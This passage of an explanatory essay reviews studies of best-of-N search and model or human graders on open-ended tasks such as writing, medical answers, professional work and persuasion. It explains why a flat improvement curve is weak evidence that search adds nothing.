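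The saving is even smaller for judges like the one in the ten-question example. Their ρ² is at most 1/9, so the study would still need at least 889 of its 1,000 labels. If a judge makes half as many errors as the system, the limit on the saving rises from a factor of two to a factor of four.

In the main tests with right-or-wrong verdicts, the possible saving exceeded a factor of two only when leading models judged the much weaker Llama-2 7B. These limits apply to scoring a single system. Measuring only the difference between two systems may save somewhat more, because some of the judge's errors cancel.

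### Errors that a model can neither fix nor see

If a model is worst at judging the cases it can't solve, its grades will hide the improvements that matter most. *User Feedback Provides a Unique Signal that LLMs Can not Detect* (Don-Yehiya, Choshen and Abend, 2026) tested this with answers to 500 difficult prompts, mainly in programming and mathematics. Gemini 3 Flash planted four kinds of error, such as deleting an essential detail or swapping cause and effect, which gave 2,000 faulty answers. A model then revised each faulty answer twice, once with a note explaining how to fix the error and once without.

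The small model Qwen3-8B fixed 574 of the answers only when it had the note. Each of these answers had two revisions, one with the error and one without, so one was the correct choice. Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of revisions from this group. It chose the corrected one 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without the note, but only 72.2% of the time when it too had needed the note.

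Gemini 3.1 Pro, a stronger judge, also had trouble with these errors. In 205 cases where Flash had needed the note to fix the error, the judge compared Flash's revisions with and without the note and chose the corrected one only 54.6% of the time, counting ties as failures. Across all 2,000 answers, Flash fixed the error 95.6% of the time with the note and 86.3% without it. But the judge preferred the revision without the note in 37.8% of cases and the one with it in 27.2%, and called the rest ties. Some of those preferences may be reasonable, since both revisions often fixed the error and the one without the note may have been better in other ways.

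Lack of skill only partly explains the judge's mistakes. When it compared each original answer with a faulty but otherwise nearly identical copy, it chose the original 97% to 99% of the time. Even if all of its failures were among the 205 hard cases, it would have been right in more than three quarters of those cases. It seems, then, that the judge can detect most of the errors but gives them too little weight when the answers also differ in style and structure. Asking it to check a specific point might help more than replacing it.

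The 15.5-point gap may also have a simpler cause, which is that some errors are subtle for everyone and would be harder both to fix and to notice. The result also calls for caution because a model decided which revisions still contained the error, although its decisions on the planted errors matched human annotation well (kappa = 0.81).

### Judges that fall behind stronger models

Model judges, like the HumanEval tests, can do worse as the answers improve. In *On the Shelf Life of Fine-Tuned LLM-Judges*, Singh, Xu and colleagues (2026) trained three judge models with three methods each, using difficult mathematics problems with known answers. The judges compared pairs of answers, one right and one wrong, from the same model, much like a candidate pool. The training answers came from weaker models that solved 17% to 26% of the problems. On answers from models that solved 42% to 50%, all nine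 judges were less accurate, by 0.9 to 6.2 percentage points.

Obvious mistakes may become rarer as models improve. In *Variation in Verification* (2025), model judges caught fewer wrong answers from stronger models. Those answers were less likely to contain obvious signs of error, such as contradictions.

Singh and colleagues found modest drops, and newer training data helped. Judges trained on the stronger models' answers were 0.3 to 7.6 points more accurate on such answers than judges trained on the weaker models' answers. An answer key can supply the new training labels for mathematics, but labels for cover letters would have to come from someone who can already tell which letters are better.

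### Lay and expert graders

Human graders can have ceilings too. In *What Users Cannot See*, Chi, Ganesan and colleagues (2026) studied emotional support from GPT-5.6. The model answered about 3,000 Reddit posts from people who were venting or seeking advice. It answered each post in three ways: with no special instructions, as a friend, and as a therapist. One behavior they studied was endorsement, which mainly means agreeing with the user's account of what happened and who was at fault. The model endorsed users more as a friend than it did with no special instructions, and less as a therapist.

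The researchers then had 94 members of the public rate 90 of the responses, and two clinically trained annotators code 60 of them. The majority of lay raters noticed 18 (60%) of the 30 instances of endorsement that both annotators had marked. When both annotators found no endorsement, the lay majority agreed 86% of the time. Lay raters gave the friend an average of 2.87 for helpfulness and the therapist 2.78, on a scale from 0 to 4.

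If search replaced friend-like answers with therapist-like ones, these helpfulness ratings would barely change. The raters weren't necessarily wrong, since endorsement can be the right response when someone has suffered an injustice. A single question about helpfulness is like a rubric that leaves out the quality that changed. Adding raters would not fix this, but asking about endorsement might.

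Lay raters had trouble even when asked about endorsement directly. The reliability of a single rater was 0.08, so by the Spearman–Brown formula a panel would need about 46 people to reach 0.80, and its average could still differ from the experts' view. By the pass-rate formula, the lay majority would record a true fall of 10 percentage points in endorsement as a fall of 4.6, but the figures are similar for comforting the user (4.5) and offering a different perspective (4.7). Lay raters missed more endorsement partly because they were less inclined to report it, and they were not clearly worse at telling whether it was present.

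The experts are also an imperfect standard. They agreed with each other on endorsement at a kappa of only 0.40, and with just 30 instances, the uncertainty range around the 60% is 42% to 75%. Two model judges agreed with the experts' average ratings at kappas of 0.63 and 0.65, so a different grader need not always be expensive.

### Is judging easier than producing?

If judging work is generally easier than producing it, grader ceilings should be well above the quality of current work, and the grader should rarely be the reason a curve is flat. Motwani and colleagues argue that in fiction, judging is easier than producing because a writer has to search a vast range of possible stories for one that is both good and new, while a reader only has to assess the story on the page. Their best-of-N results support this argument, and the larger of the two models they tested gained more at every pool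 size.

The mathematical evidence supports the same conclusion. In a study by Pandit and colleagues, Claude Sonnet 4 wrote only four fully correct solutions out of 72. When it checked whole solutions by several models, the average of its accuracy on correct solutions and its accuracy on incorrect ones was 78%, compared with 50% for guessing.

These results show that a model can judge better than it writes. But a grader used to measure quality has to accurately judge the work of what may be a stronger model with 16 attempts, and to distinguish a good letter from a slightly better one.

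Producing a good answer is sometimes easier than judging one. *Answer Matching Outperforms Multiple Choice for Language Model Evaluation* (2025) compares the two tasks to darts, where a bigger board is easier to hit but its exact edge can still be hard to locate. Thousands of different cover letters would be good enough, so writing one may be easier than deciding whether a borderline letter qualifies. Writing a rubric is also a form of producing, because its author has to think of the possible strengths in advance. *Judging Is Not Enumerating* (2026) reports that models asked to list acceptable answers silently leave out valid ones. A grader that can recognize an excellent letter may therefore have written a rubric that gives it no credit.

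The gap between judging and producing also varies by task. *The Future of Facts* (2026) distinguishes recognizing a fact, checking a computation and appreciating beauty. A chess move, a legal brief and a poem depend on these abilities in different proportions.

Some chess moves fit the objection. If a queen sacrifice forces checkmate in two moves, a club player can check every reply and confirm that it works, even if they would never have found it. But judging a quiet rook move that pays off 20 moves later requires much of the same calculation as finding it. A club player therefore grades such moves poorly, but a chess engine can grade them far better than any person. A researcher can also compare two candidate moves by having many games played from each and counting the wins.

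A clerk can check whether a case cited in a legal brief exists and supports the point. Noticing that the brief omits a stronger precedent is harder, because the grader has to think of the precedent. Comparing two briefs helps, since the better one may include what the other lacks. But deciding which argument would persuade a judge takes legal skill, and the eventual ruling is a slow and noisy test that also depends on the facts of the case. A grader may therefore recognize improvements in citations but miss many improvements in strategy.

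A poem has no comparable outside test. *The Future of Facts* notes that people can recognize Shakespeare's brilliance without being able to explain or reproduce it. But *The Reader is the Metric* (2025) cites research in which lay readers preferred AI-generated texts even to Shakespeare's. Its own analysis identifies a group of mostly lay readers who prioritize rich language and accessibility, so lay readers' preference for AI-generated texts may reflect taste more than a lack of skill.

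In *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025), readers with graduate training in writing agreed more about the quality of literary excerpts than general readers did, with a kappa of 0.41 compared with 0.08. As with the expert grant readers, the higher agreement could come from skill or from shared taste.

*Can Good Writing Be Generative?* (Chakrabarty and Dhillon, 2026) compared trained writers' and language models' imitations of 50 acclaimed authors. When the models worked from prompts alone, expert judges preferred the human version in 82.7% of blind comparisons. After the researchers trained the models further on those authors' complete works, the experts preferred the AI version in 62%. Lay judges preferred the AI writing both times, so a study that recorded only which side they favored would have missed the experts' reversal.

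## What experiments on open-ended tasks have found

Reported gains from search on open-ended tasks range from almost none to very large. The experiments use different graders and different methods of choosing answers, so a large gain in one does not necessarily conflict with a small gain in another.

### A steep curve for mathematics and a shallow one for prose

Ahmed and Elafifi ran the same kind of search on tasks with and without an answer key. They gave a small model, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct, 120 open-ended requests (such as brainstorming, creative writing and general questions), 80 questions that mostly call for a long answer, and 50 mathematics problems. The model answered each prompt 64 times, and the system chose an answer from the largest group of similar ones. GPT-4o-mini, which had no part in the selection, scored the chosen prose answers from 1 to 10. A separate run used 200 mathematics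 problems and up to 32 answers to each.

The table gives the average gain over a single answer, with 95% intervals in parentheses. The mathematics column is from the run with 200 problems.

| Answers per prompt | Mathematics (percentage points) | Open-ended requests (points out of 10) | Long answers (points out of 10) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | +4.0 (1.0 to 7.5) | +0.03 (−0.14 to 0.19) | +0.04 (−0.35 to 0.41) |
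| 8 | +7.0 (3.0 to 11.5) | +0.13 (−0.03 to 0.31) | +0.10 (−0.26 to 0.44) |
| 16 | +8.0 (3.5 to 12.5) | +0.12 (−0.07 to 0.31) | +0.09 (−0.33 to 0.51) |
| 32 | +8.5 (4.0 to 13.0) | +0.15 (−0.03 to 0.35) | +0.17 (−0.26 to 0.60) |
| 64 | Not run | +0.24 (0.05 to 0.44) | +0.09 (−0.36 to 0.54) |

On open-ended requests, only the interval for 64 answers excludes zero, and it barely does. The gain was also small for two other models, Llama-3.2-3B and Gemma-2-2B. Averaged over two runs, the largest gain at any budget was 0.30 points for Qwen, 0.29 for Llama and 0.18 for Gemma. These figures slightly overstate the gains because each is the best of six budgets.

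The results for long answers are much less certain, and are compatible with either a gain of half a point or a small loss. Of the 80 questions, 76 came from TruthfulQA, a collection designed to draw out popular misconceptions. If the model shares a misconception, most of its answers will repeat it and voting will select it. Some answers may therefore have improved while others got worse.

### Could the judge have missed a larger gain?

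Ahmed and Elafifi conclude that the candidate answers limit the gain on open-ended requests, and they give four reasons for not blaming the judge:

- It did register a small gain from voting.
- Its scores covered the full scale, with a standard deviation of 2.37 points.
- A second judge, Llama-3.1-8B, ranked 480 answers in a broadly similar order, with a correlation of 0.60.
- The two researchers scored 100 open-ended answers without seeing the judge's scores. Their average ratings had a correlation of 0.79 with the judge's, slightly above their correlation of 0.73 with each other.

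The human check is the most informative of these, but its answers spanned the whole range of scores. In search, a judge must compare similar answers to the same prompt, where agreement is usually lower. If the judge's errors are equally large in both cases, a correlation of 0.79 among answers whose scores have a standard deviation of 2.37 points would fall to about 0.33 among answers whose quality has a standard deviation of half a point.

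Random errors would widen the interval but not hide a large gain. The true gain could be far above the interval only if the judge compressed the scale or overlooked the qualities that improved. None of the four reasons rules this out. For example, a rank correlation would be the same if the judge scored every two-point improvement as one point.

The judge also scored answers about 1.6 points higher than the researchers did, on average. A constant difference would not affect the gain, but a single answer already scored about 7.7, so the judge may have had little room to score a better answer higher.

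The judge did record a gain when the researchers tested the base model, the version not yet trained to act as an assistant. On 40 prompts, voting among its answers raised the average score from 5.53 to 6.20. The judge can therefore detect an improvement of two-thirds of a point, but these answers were much worse to begin with, which left more room for improvement. Even if the judge can tell poor answers from passable ones, it may not reliably detect the difference between good and excellent work.

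### Voting does not look for the best answer

The selector is a bigger problem for Ahmed and Elafifi's conclusion. They reasoned that if a weak selector were keeping the gain small, a better one would increase it. They replaced their method with a simpler form of voting and found almost no difference (0.03 points, with an interval from −0.04 to 0.10).

However, both methods return a typical answer. If the pharmacist's five letters deserve scores of 5, 6, 7, 8 and 9, a typical letter is a 7, the same as the average single draft. Voting can still help by avoiding the occasional terrible letter, which may explain the small gain, but it doesn't select for the 9. *ModeX* (Choi and Li, 2026) tested a similar voting method on summaries, code and mathematics, and used best-of-16 with a reward model as its gold standard.

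The selectors in Ahmed and Elafifi's study all chose among answers without judging their quality. One returned the longest answer and did no better than a single draft. Another asked the model to pick the answer most consistent with the rest, which gained 0.33 points with eight answers (0.15 to 0.53) but nothing with 64.

The pool of 64 includes the first eight answers, so by the judge's own scores its best answers must beat a single draft by at least 0.33 points on average, which is more than the gain from voting. Some of the 0.33 was probably luck, because the averages over two runs imply a best gain of only about 0.13 in the second run. The study does not report how the best of the 64 answers scored, which would have been a more direct test.

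Grouping answers by meaning gives evidence about how varied the pool of answers is. For the median open-ended prompt, the largest group held 97% of the answers from Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct but only 38% of those from its base version. The contrast may be less sharp than these figures suggest. Both supposedly come from eight answers per prompt, but eight answers could give a median of 94% or 100%, not 97%, which looks more like 62 answers out of 64. On the separate set of 40 prompts, with eight answers each, the shares were 100% for the instruct model and 75% for the base model.

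Answers with the same meaning can also differ in quality. Two letters may describe the same hospital experience, one vividly and one in clichés. Ahmed and Elafifi caution that their measure can group answers that share a template but differ in content.

They also tried raising the temperature, the setting that controls how random the model's choices are. The answers became more varied, but a single answer scored 0.81 points lower, and voting recovered 0.17 points. Selecting for quality might have recovered more. By the earlier formula, a selector with a within-prompt correlation of 0.5 would gain 1.17 points from 64 answers if their quality had a standard deviation of one point.

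### Choosing with the marking scheme in hand

When small models write many answers to the same question, some can be much better than others. *From Judgment Quality to Downstream Utility* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested best-of-N on 200 medical and 200 scientific questions. Qwen2.5-1.5B-Instruct and Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct wrote up to 40 answers to each question. Two other models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3-30B-A3B, each selected an answer separately, and a larger model, GPT-OSS-120B, graded the selected answers.

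The average gain over a single answer rose from 7.8 points out of 100 with four answers to 17.2 with 40. The bell-curve formula predicts similar growth, from 7.8 to about 16.4. The average score of all the answers stayed close to that of a single answer, so the gain came from selection.

But the selectors read the same weighted criteria that the grader later used to score their choices. A system writing a cover letter would not normally have the recruiter's private checklist, so the experiment does not show that a selector without the criteria could find the better answers.

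It does show that the pools contained answers that met more of the criteria. This is a reason to doubt that a small model's answers are equally good just because they are similar in meaning. Zhang and colleagues even used a lower temperature than Ahmed and Elafifi, 0.7 instead of 1.0. But the tasks were different. A medical answer can easily leave out one of several required facts, while 64 pieces of advice about buying a horse may be about equally useful.

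The measured gain also covers only what the criteria describe. A selector could have favored answers that met every criterion but were tedious to read, and the measuring grader might not have penalized them. One of the selectors is from the same model family as the measuring grader, so the two may share biases. Shared biases can't explain the whole result, because answers chosen by the Qwen selector also beat a single answer in every test.

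In another experiment, a judge used the criteria only to pick one to three generic hints from a list of eight, such as checking factual claims. It then wrote feedback without seeing the criteria, and the original model revised its answer. Average scores rose in all eight combinations of models and subjects, by 1.1 to 22.8 points. Much less of the marking scheme reached the final answer this way. But Zhang and colleagues compared the revision only with the first answer, so a second attempt might have produced part of the gain even without feedback.

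Beam search sometimes made answers worse even though the judge was given the criteria. On scientific questions, a single answer from Llama-3.1-8B scored 55.1. With GPT-OSS-20B scoring unfinished answers, the smallest search scored 40.5, a larger one 45.4 and the largest 51.0. A plot of only the three searches would show a steep improvement, even though all three scored below the single answer.

### Professional writers rank the best of 20 edits

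A test with human graders found a clear gain from selection. Chakrabarty, Laban and Wu (2025), in *AI-Slop to AI-Polish?*, started with 100 drafts of literary fiction, non-fiction and marketing by GPT-4o and Llama 3.1 70B. For each draft, a model trained on writers' edits produced 20 edited versions by identifying weak passages, such as clichés or needless exposition, and rewriting them.

The selector was a reward model called WQRM, which the researchers had trained on 1,000 AI-written paragraphs and experts' edited versions of them. It scored each edit and picked the highest-scoring one. Three writers from a group of nine professionals then ranked three versions of each text, with a lower rank being better.

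| Version | Average rank |
|---|---|
| First draft | 2.26 |
| Random edit | 2.09 |
| Edit with the highest score | 1.58 |

The selected edit ranked 0.68 places better than the draft and 0.51 places better than a random edit, so selection seems to have contributed more than editing. The comparison may understate the selector's contribution, because the researchers discarded edits that scored below the draft before drawing the random one.

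In one example, a narrator remembers handing a first novel to their father. The draft scored 3.30, a random edit 4.43 and the selected edit 6.84. The draft calls the father's faith "a quiet prediction slipping past his lips". The selected edit cuts most such phrases and ends with "I swear I can still hear him now."

The writers agreed with WQRM more often when its scores were further apart. When two versions differed by no more than half a point, an individual writer preferred the higher-scoring one only 55% of the time, compared with 80% when they differed by more than three points. The 55% could mean that the writers could not see a real difference in quality, that the two versions were equally good, or that the writers had different preferences.

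Chakrabarty and colleagues tested only one pool size, so the results do not show whether four edits would have been almost as good or 200 much better. The writers may also have preferred the kind of writing that WQRM scores highly, because the researchers recruited them through master's programs in creative writing, and students from such programs had edited the paragraphs used to train WQRM. Still, this is stronger evidence than a gain measured by the selector itself, because the writers had no part in choosing the edits.

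### When the grader prefers the worse version

A general-purpose model used as the judge might have scored the same improvement as a loss. Chakrabarty and colleagues compiled the Writing Quality Benchmark, which contains 4,729 comparisons from five datasets, and tested how often different judges picked the preferred text. The table shows three of the datasets. Random guessing would score about 50%.

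| Judge | Published authors or AI imitations | Original or edited AI paragraphs | Responses compared by users | Average of all five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 7.5% | 37.8% | 55.4% | 40.9% |
| o1 | 25.8% | 39.8% | 56.7% | 51.7% |
| o3 | 67.7% | 41.4% | 59.6% | 64.3% |
| Pangram, an AI-text detector | 100.0% | 56.5% | 48.4% | 65.0% |
| WQRM | 99.8% | 72.6% | 51.0% | 74.3% |

o1 wrongly chose the AI imitation over the published author's paragraph about three-quarters of the time, so it was not guessing, even though its average is close to chance. GPT-4o made the same mistake more than nine times in ten.

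The comparisons of original and edited paragraphs most closely resemble the choice among 20 edits. GPT-4o, o1 and o3 all scored well below 50% on them, so they usually picked the version that professional writers liked less. If the selected edit were truly better than the draft in 75% of cases, the measured win rate under the earlier formula would be only 44% for a judge with GPT-4o's accuracy of 37.8%.

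These models are all from 2024 or 2025, and o3 did much better than GPT-4o overall, so newer judges may not make the same mistakes. But a higher average would not by itself show that a judge can pick the best of several candidates from the same model. Pangram, which detects AI text and does not assess quality, matched o3's average because two of the datasets include many comparisons between human and AI writing. Detecting AI text does not help when one model wrote every candidate.

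WQRM did no better than chance at predicting which responses ordinary users preferred, although their votes may be noisy. If it were used to select cover letters, trained writers might think the letters had improved while recruiters saw no difference.

WQRM's accuracy also did not carry over to long stories. *StoryAlign* (Xia, Peng and colleagues, 2026) tested whether reward models could pick the story people preferred from sets of four, with stories averaging about 3,000 words. WQRM, which was trained on texts of 150 to 400 words, was right 24.0% of the time, compared with 25% for guessing. GPT-4o, which did badly on the edited paragraphs, was right 66.3% of the time. A selector's accuracy on one kind of writing may therefore be a poor predictor of its accuracy on another.

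### Ranking every story in the pool

Xia and colleagues also had people rank whole pools of stories. Llama-3.1-70B wrote a pool of 16 stories for each of about 100 premises. Two annotators independently ranked each pool, and a senior annotator settled disagreements. Different reward models then each chose a story from the pool, and the researchers checked which choice people had ranked higher.

The two models the team trained for stories, both called StoryReward, clearly beat the others. People ranked a StoryReward model's choice below the other model's in fewer than 30% of comparisons. Some comparisons were ties because both models chose the same story.

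The result suggests that the pools contained differences people could recognize and that some selectors missed them. If all 16 stories had been equally good, luck would have decided the forced ranking, and no selector could have consistently chosen higher-ranked stories than another. A study using one of the weaker selectors might have found a flat curve because its selector missed these differences.

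The researchers compared selectors with one another, not with a single draft, so the experiment does not measure the gain from search. Their rankings could show how much search improved the average rank, because a story chosen at random from 16 has an expected rank of 8.5, which can be compared with the average rank of the selected stories. That comparison would not show how much better the selected stories were, since ranks do not measure the size of differences in quality.

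A second test used prompts from a creative-writing benchmark, 16 stories by the smaller Llama-3.1-8B, and an automated grader. Stories chosen by the better StoryReward model scored 2.72, while those chosen by five other reward models scored between 2.24 and 2.36. This test also lacked a single-draft baseline. The grader had picked the preferred story in 94% of sets written entirely by models, but in only 54% of sets where a human wrote the preferred story. Models had helped label the first group, so the 94% may partly reflect agreement between models.

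StoryReward may also favor uneven sentence lengths, a surface feature. The stories its better version chose had more extreme variation in sentence length than the benchmark's preferred stories, by 11.8% on the researchers' measure (12.8% when it chose the wrong story and 10.7% when it chose correctly). Xia and colleagues suggest that it may have learned to treat this variation as a sign of quality because human writing often has it. With a large enough pool, such a selector might pick erratic stories instead of good ones.

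Xia and colleagues also suggest that their model still struggles to pick the best of several similar, high-quality stories. This is the choice that matters most when a strong writer produces all the stories.

### Professional work with expert graders

GDPval, the benchmark of professional tasks, has one of the most careful grading procedures of these studies, but it does not isolate the effect of search. Its open set has 220 tasks from 44 occupations, such as preparing a spreadsheet or a legal document. Experts from the relevant occupation compare a model's work with a human professional's without being told which is which. Each comparison takes more than an hour on average. In the main results, each model attempted every task three times, and three experts graded each attempt.

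An automated grader based on GPT-5 agreed with the experts 66% of the time, not far below the experts' 71% agreement with one another. Patwardhan and colleagues count it as half an agreement when one grader picks a winner and the other calls a tie. They report that agreement is highest for weaker models, whose work is easier to distinguish from a professional's and less likely to win.

Experts would agree more often about weaker models even if they were no better at judging them, because weaker models win less often. GPT-4o won 12.5% of its comparisons. If we ignore ties, two graders who each picked its work at random 12.5% of the time would agree in 78% of cases. At GPT-5's win rate of 39%, random graders would agree in only 52%. Lower agreement on stronger models therefore doesn't prove that experts are losing the ability to judge them, although closer contests are probably harder to judge.

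When other experts reviewed the comparisons GPT-5 had lost, they judged the model's work better than the human's in 23% of their ratings, which suggests how unstable individual verdicts are. This is about what the agreement rate predicts. If experts disagree on 29% of comparisons, and the model loses the first reading in half of those, then about 24% of its losses should become wins on a second reading.

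The automated grader agreed less with experts about the work of strong OpenAI models. Patwardhan and colleagues link this to models' tendency to favor their own answers. That tendency could matter for search, because the researchers also had GPT-5 choose the best of its own four attempts.

That best-of-4 step was one of several changes that together raised GPT-5's win rate with human graders by about five percentage points. The researchers also gave the model a long prompt about checking its work and let it retrieve material from the internet. The model inspected its documents as images in 97% of attempts, up from 15%. The black squares that had appeared in more than half of its PDFs disappeared, and the share of PowerPoint files with serious formatting errors fell from 86% to 64%.

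Formatting was the main reason GPT-5 had been losing, so these improvements could account for the entire five points. Best-of-4 might have produced most of the gain, produced none of it, or made it smaller. Finding out would require comparing one attempt with the best of four, with the same prompt and tools. The researchers' 2026 conference abstract again credits scaffolding in general and doesn't isolate the effect of the selection step.

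Comparing outputs with a human professional's work can also hide progress. If search turns a terrible spreadsheet into a mediocre one, the professional's version wins both times. Experts would see the improvement if they compared the version produced with search directly with one from a single attempt.

Nevertheless, the win rates of o3 and GPT-5 among expert graders increased when the models spent more effort reasoning before they answered. This suggests that experts can detect improvements in professional work when the improvements are large enough, although the models were not searching over several finished candidates.

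### Measuring what the text does to readers

Researchers can measure the outcome of some tasks without asking anyone to grade the text. In *The Levers of Political Persuasion with Conversational AI*, Hackenburg, Tappin and colleagues (2025) had people in Britain discuss political issues with language models that were trying to persuade them. Participants reported how much they agreed with a set of statements before and after the conversation. The researchers measured success by comparing their opinions with those of a control group that had no such conversation. The three experiments included 76,977 people in total.

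At each turn of a conversation, the system searched by writing at least 12 possible replies and using a reward model to pick the one predicted to be most persuasive. The researchers had trained the reward model, a version of GPT-4o, on 56,283 earlier conversations to predict changes in belief.

| Models writing the replies | Extra opinion change from selection |
|---|---|
| Open-source Llama models, study 2 | +2.32 percentage points |
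| Commercial models, study 2 | −0.08 |
| Commercial models, study 3 | +0.80 |
| Commercial models, both studies combined | +0.63 |

Selection substantially improved the persuasiveness of the open-source models. It raised the effect of the smaller one, Llama3.1-8B, from about six percentage points to about nine, making it at least as persuasive as one version of GPT-4o.

For the commercial models, the second study alone did not detect a gain. Its reported p-value of 0.864 implies an interval from about −1.0 to +0.8 points, which is compatible with the gain in the third study. The combined gain of 0.63 points is statistically significant, so a single study can miss an effect of this size even with thousands of participants.

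Hackenburg and colleagues suggest that the commercial models gained less because their replies were more consistent, so the selector had fewer differences to choose between. This resembles Ahmed and Elafifi's explanation, but Hackenburg and colleagues' selector was meant to pick the best reply instead of the typical one. The suggestion has some indirect support. Selection in the third study added 1.15 factual claims per conversation for the open-source models but only 0.32 for the commercial ones, and conversations with more claims tended to be more persuasive.

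A weaker selector could produce the same pattern. The reward model may have been worse at distinguishing between polished replies by commercial models, even if some were more persuasive than others. To separate the two explanations, researchers would need to know how much the 12 replies varied in persuasiveness, which is difficult because each participant hears only one reply at each turn.

Measuring opinion change avoids some of the problems of grading, because there is no grader to give full marks too early or overlook a criterion. But people's opinions still vary for many reasons unrelated to the reply, and opinion change measures only persuasion. The methods that made the models more persuasive also tended to make their claims less accurate, so a grader who wanted an honest discussion might have seen no improvement, or a loss.

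### Which explanations each experiment leaves open

The table compares the experiments with the four explanations of a flat curve. For studies that found a gain, the entries give reasons the gain might be smaller than it could have been, or might not appear to other graders.

| Experiment and result | (1) Nothing better in the pool | (2) Selector misses the better answer | (3) Measuring grader misses the gain | (4) Selector rewards a flaw |
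|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ahmed and Elafifi, open-ended requests: +0.24 out of 10 | Possible, but the best answer's score is unknown | Likely, because voting seeks a typical answer | Possible if the judge compresses the scale | No clear sign |
| Ahmed and Elafifi, long answers: no clear change | Possible | Likely, for the same reason | Possible, and the interval is wide | Possible if voting favors misconceptions |
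| Zhang and colleagues, best-of-N: +7.8 to +17.2 out of 100 | Ruled out for the listed criteria | Possible for a selector without the criteria | Ruled out for the listed criteria | Possible for flaws the criteria omit |
| Chakrabarty and colleagues: average rank of 1.58 for the selected edit, 2.26 for the draft | Ruled out | Possible when scores are close | Ruled out for professional writers, likely for GPT-4o | Possible for readers with other tastes |
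| Xia and colleagues: better selectors won, with no single-draft comparison | Unlikely | Likely for the weaker selectors | Unlikely, because people ranked the whole pool | Possible, through sentence length |
| Patwardhan and colleagues, best-of-4: part of a five-point gain | Possible | Possible | Possible if both versions lose to the professional's | Possible, because GPT-5 judged its own work |
| Hackenburg and colleagues, open-source models: +2.32 points | Ruled out | Possible for part of the gain | Ruled out for persuasion | Possible for accuracy |
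| Hackenburg and colleagues, commercial models: −0.08 and +0.80 points | Possible as a partial cause, through similar replies | Possible | Likely in the study that found −0.08 | Possible for accuracy |

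## The argument from a flat curve to an absent capability

A flat curve often becomes the basis for a broader claim, that search cannot improve a certain kind of work. The argument for that claim has four premises:

(1) The search budget rose and nothing else changed.

(2) The measured score did not rise.

(3) If true quality had risen by a given amount, the grading would have shown it.

(4) The search tried is a fair sample of what search can do.

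The conclusion is that search adds less than that amount on this kind of task.

The first three premises support a conclusion only about the system in the experiment, and the fourth extends it to other selectors and larger budgets. The conclusion must also state how large a gain is being ruled out. No study can rule out a gain of a hundredth of a point, so a flat curve can't show that search adds nothing, but it might show that search adds less than half a point.

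### What changed, and what counts as flat

Hariri and colleagues treat the model, its instructions, the search rule, the evaluator and the budget as parts of one system, in which changing one part can affect how another works. Ahmed and Elafifi kept their comparison fairly clean by drawing 64 answers to each prompt once and using the first 4, 8, 16 or 32 for the smaller budgets. But the budget still affected one of their selectors, a model that read all the answers at once and picked the one most consistent with the rest. Its gain had disappeared by 64 answers, perhaps only because reading so many had become too hard. The researchers had shortened the answers to make them fit, but supplying them in full did not change the result.

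The best-of-4 test of GPT-5 on professional tasks departed from the first premise more visibly, because the prompt and tools changed too. The score rose, but a similar set of changes could leave it flat if one helped and another hurt.

The second premise often comes from misreading "no significant rise" as "no rise". *Absence of evidence is not evidence of absence* (Altman and Bland, 1995) describes a trial of two treatments for bleeding from swollen veins. The trial enrolled 100 patients, although a calculation had suggested 1,800, so it had only a 5% chance of a significant result if the difference that doctors cared about was real. The investigators reported that the treatments were equally effective, but the 95% confidence interval included differences in cure rate of up to 20 percentage points. A later letter, *Confidence intervals illuminate absence of evidence* (Altman and Bland, 2004),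 criticizes a trial whose investigators dismissed adenoid removal as ineffective against ear infections, even though the confidence interval included an 18-point reduction in risk.

Counting "negative" studies can mislead in the same way. Altman and Bland also cite 24 trials of clot-dissolving drugs, mostly streptokinase, given after heart attacks. Only five found a significant benefit, yet together the trials showed a 22% reduction in deaths. If the drugs had been useless, chance would have produced about one significant result, so even five suggested that they worked. Altman and Bland blame the many non-significant results for a long delay before doctors appreciated streptokinase.

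Ahmed and Elafifi's curve for open-ended requests partly fits this pattern. The measured gain was not below zero at any budget, but only the interval for 64 answers excluded zero. This is weaker support for a gain than several separate positive trials would be, because the larger pools include the answers from the smaller ones.

### How far a null result should move belief

The third premise matters most because it determines how strongly a null result (one with no significant gain) counts as evidence against a real gain. Suppose there are 200 studies of search, and the gain is real in 100 of them and absent in the other 100. Each study has a 5% chance of a significant result when there is no gain and a 30% chance when there is one (its power). We would then expect null results from 70 of the studies with a real gain and 95 of those without. A null result therefore lowers the probability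 of a real gain from 50% to 70 in 165, or 42%.

With 90% power, only ten of the studies with a real gain would give a null result, and the chance falls to 10 in 105, or about 10%. The general rule is:

odds of a gain after a null result = odds before × (1 − power) / (1 − false-alarm rate)

| Belief in a gain before the study | After a null, 5% power | 30% power | 60% power | 90% power |
|---|---|---|---|---|
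| 20% | 20% | 16% | 10% | 3% |
| 50% | 50% | 42% | 30% | 10% |
| 80% | 80% | 75% | 63% | 30% |

The trial with 100 patients belongs in the 5% column. A null result was equally likely whether or not the important difference existed, so it provided no evidence either way.

Absence of evidence counts against a claim to the extent that the evidence would probably have turned up if the claim were true, so the saying that absence of evidence is not evidence of absence is too strong. The philosopher Elliott Sober has examined this question using fossils of intermediate species. If fossils rarely form and searchers rarely find them, we should expect a search to find none whether or not the species existed, and finding none counts only slightly against their existence.

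Several weak null results can together be strong evidence against a gain. Three independent studies with 30% power, all null, would lower a 50% belief that the gain is real to 29%, and ten would lower it to below 5%. But ten studies that use the same judge are not independent in this sense, because if the judge cannot detect the improvement, all ten will miss it.

The calculation can include this possibility. Suppose a study has 90% power if its grader can detect the improvement, but there is a 40% chance that it can't, in which case the study has only a 5% chance of a significant result. The overall power is then 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 5% = 56%, and a null result lowers a 50% belief in the improvement to 32%, rather than the 10% it would reach if the grader could certainly detect it. Even with unlimited prompts, the belief would fall only to 29%, because the doubt about the grader remains.

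### Which gains a flat result rules out

These figures depend on a starting belief, which reasonable people may not share. Mayo and Spanos (2006), in *Severe Testing as a Basic Concept in a Neyman–Pearson Philosophy of Induction*, avoid starting beliefs by asking how well a study has tested a claim instead of how probable the claim is. They would measure the severity of the test of the claim that a gain is at most 0.3 points by calculating the probability that the study would have measured a larger gain than it did if the true gain were 0.3. If that probability is high, the claim has passed a test that had a good chance of exposing it as false.

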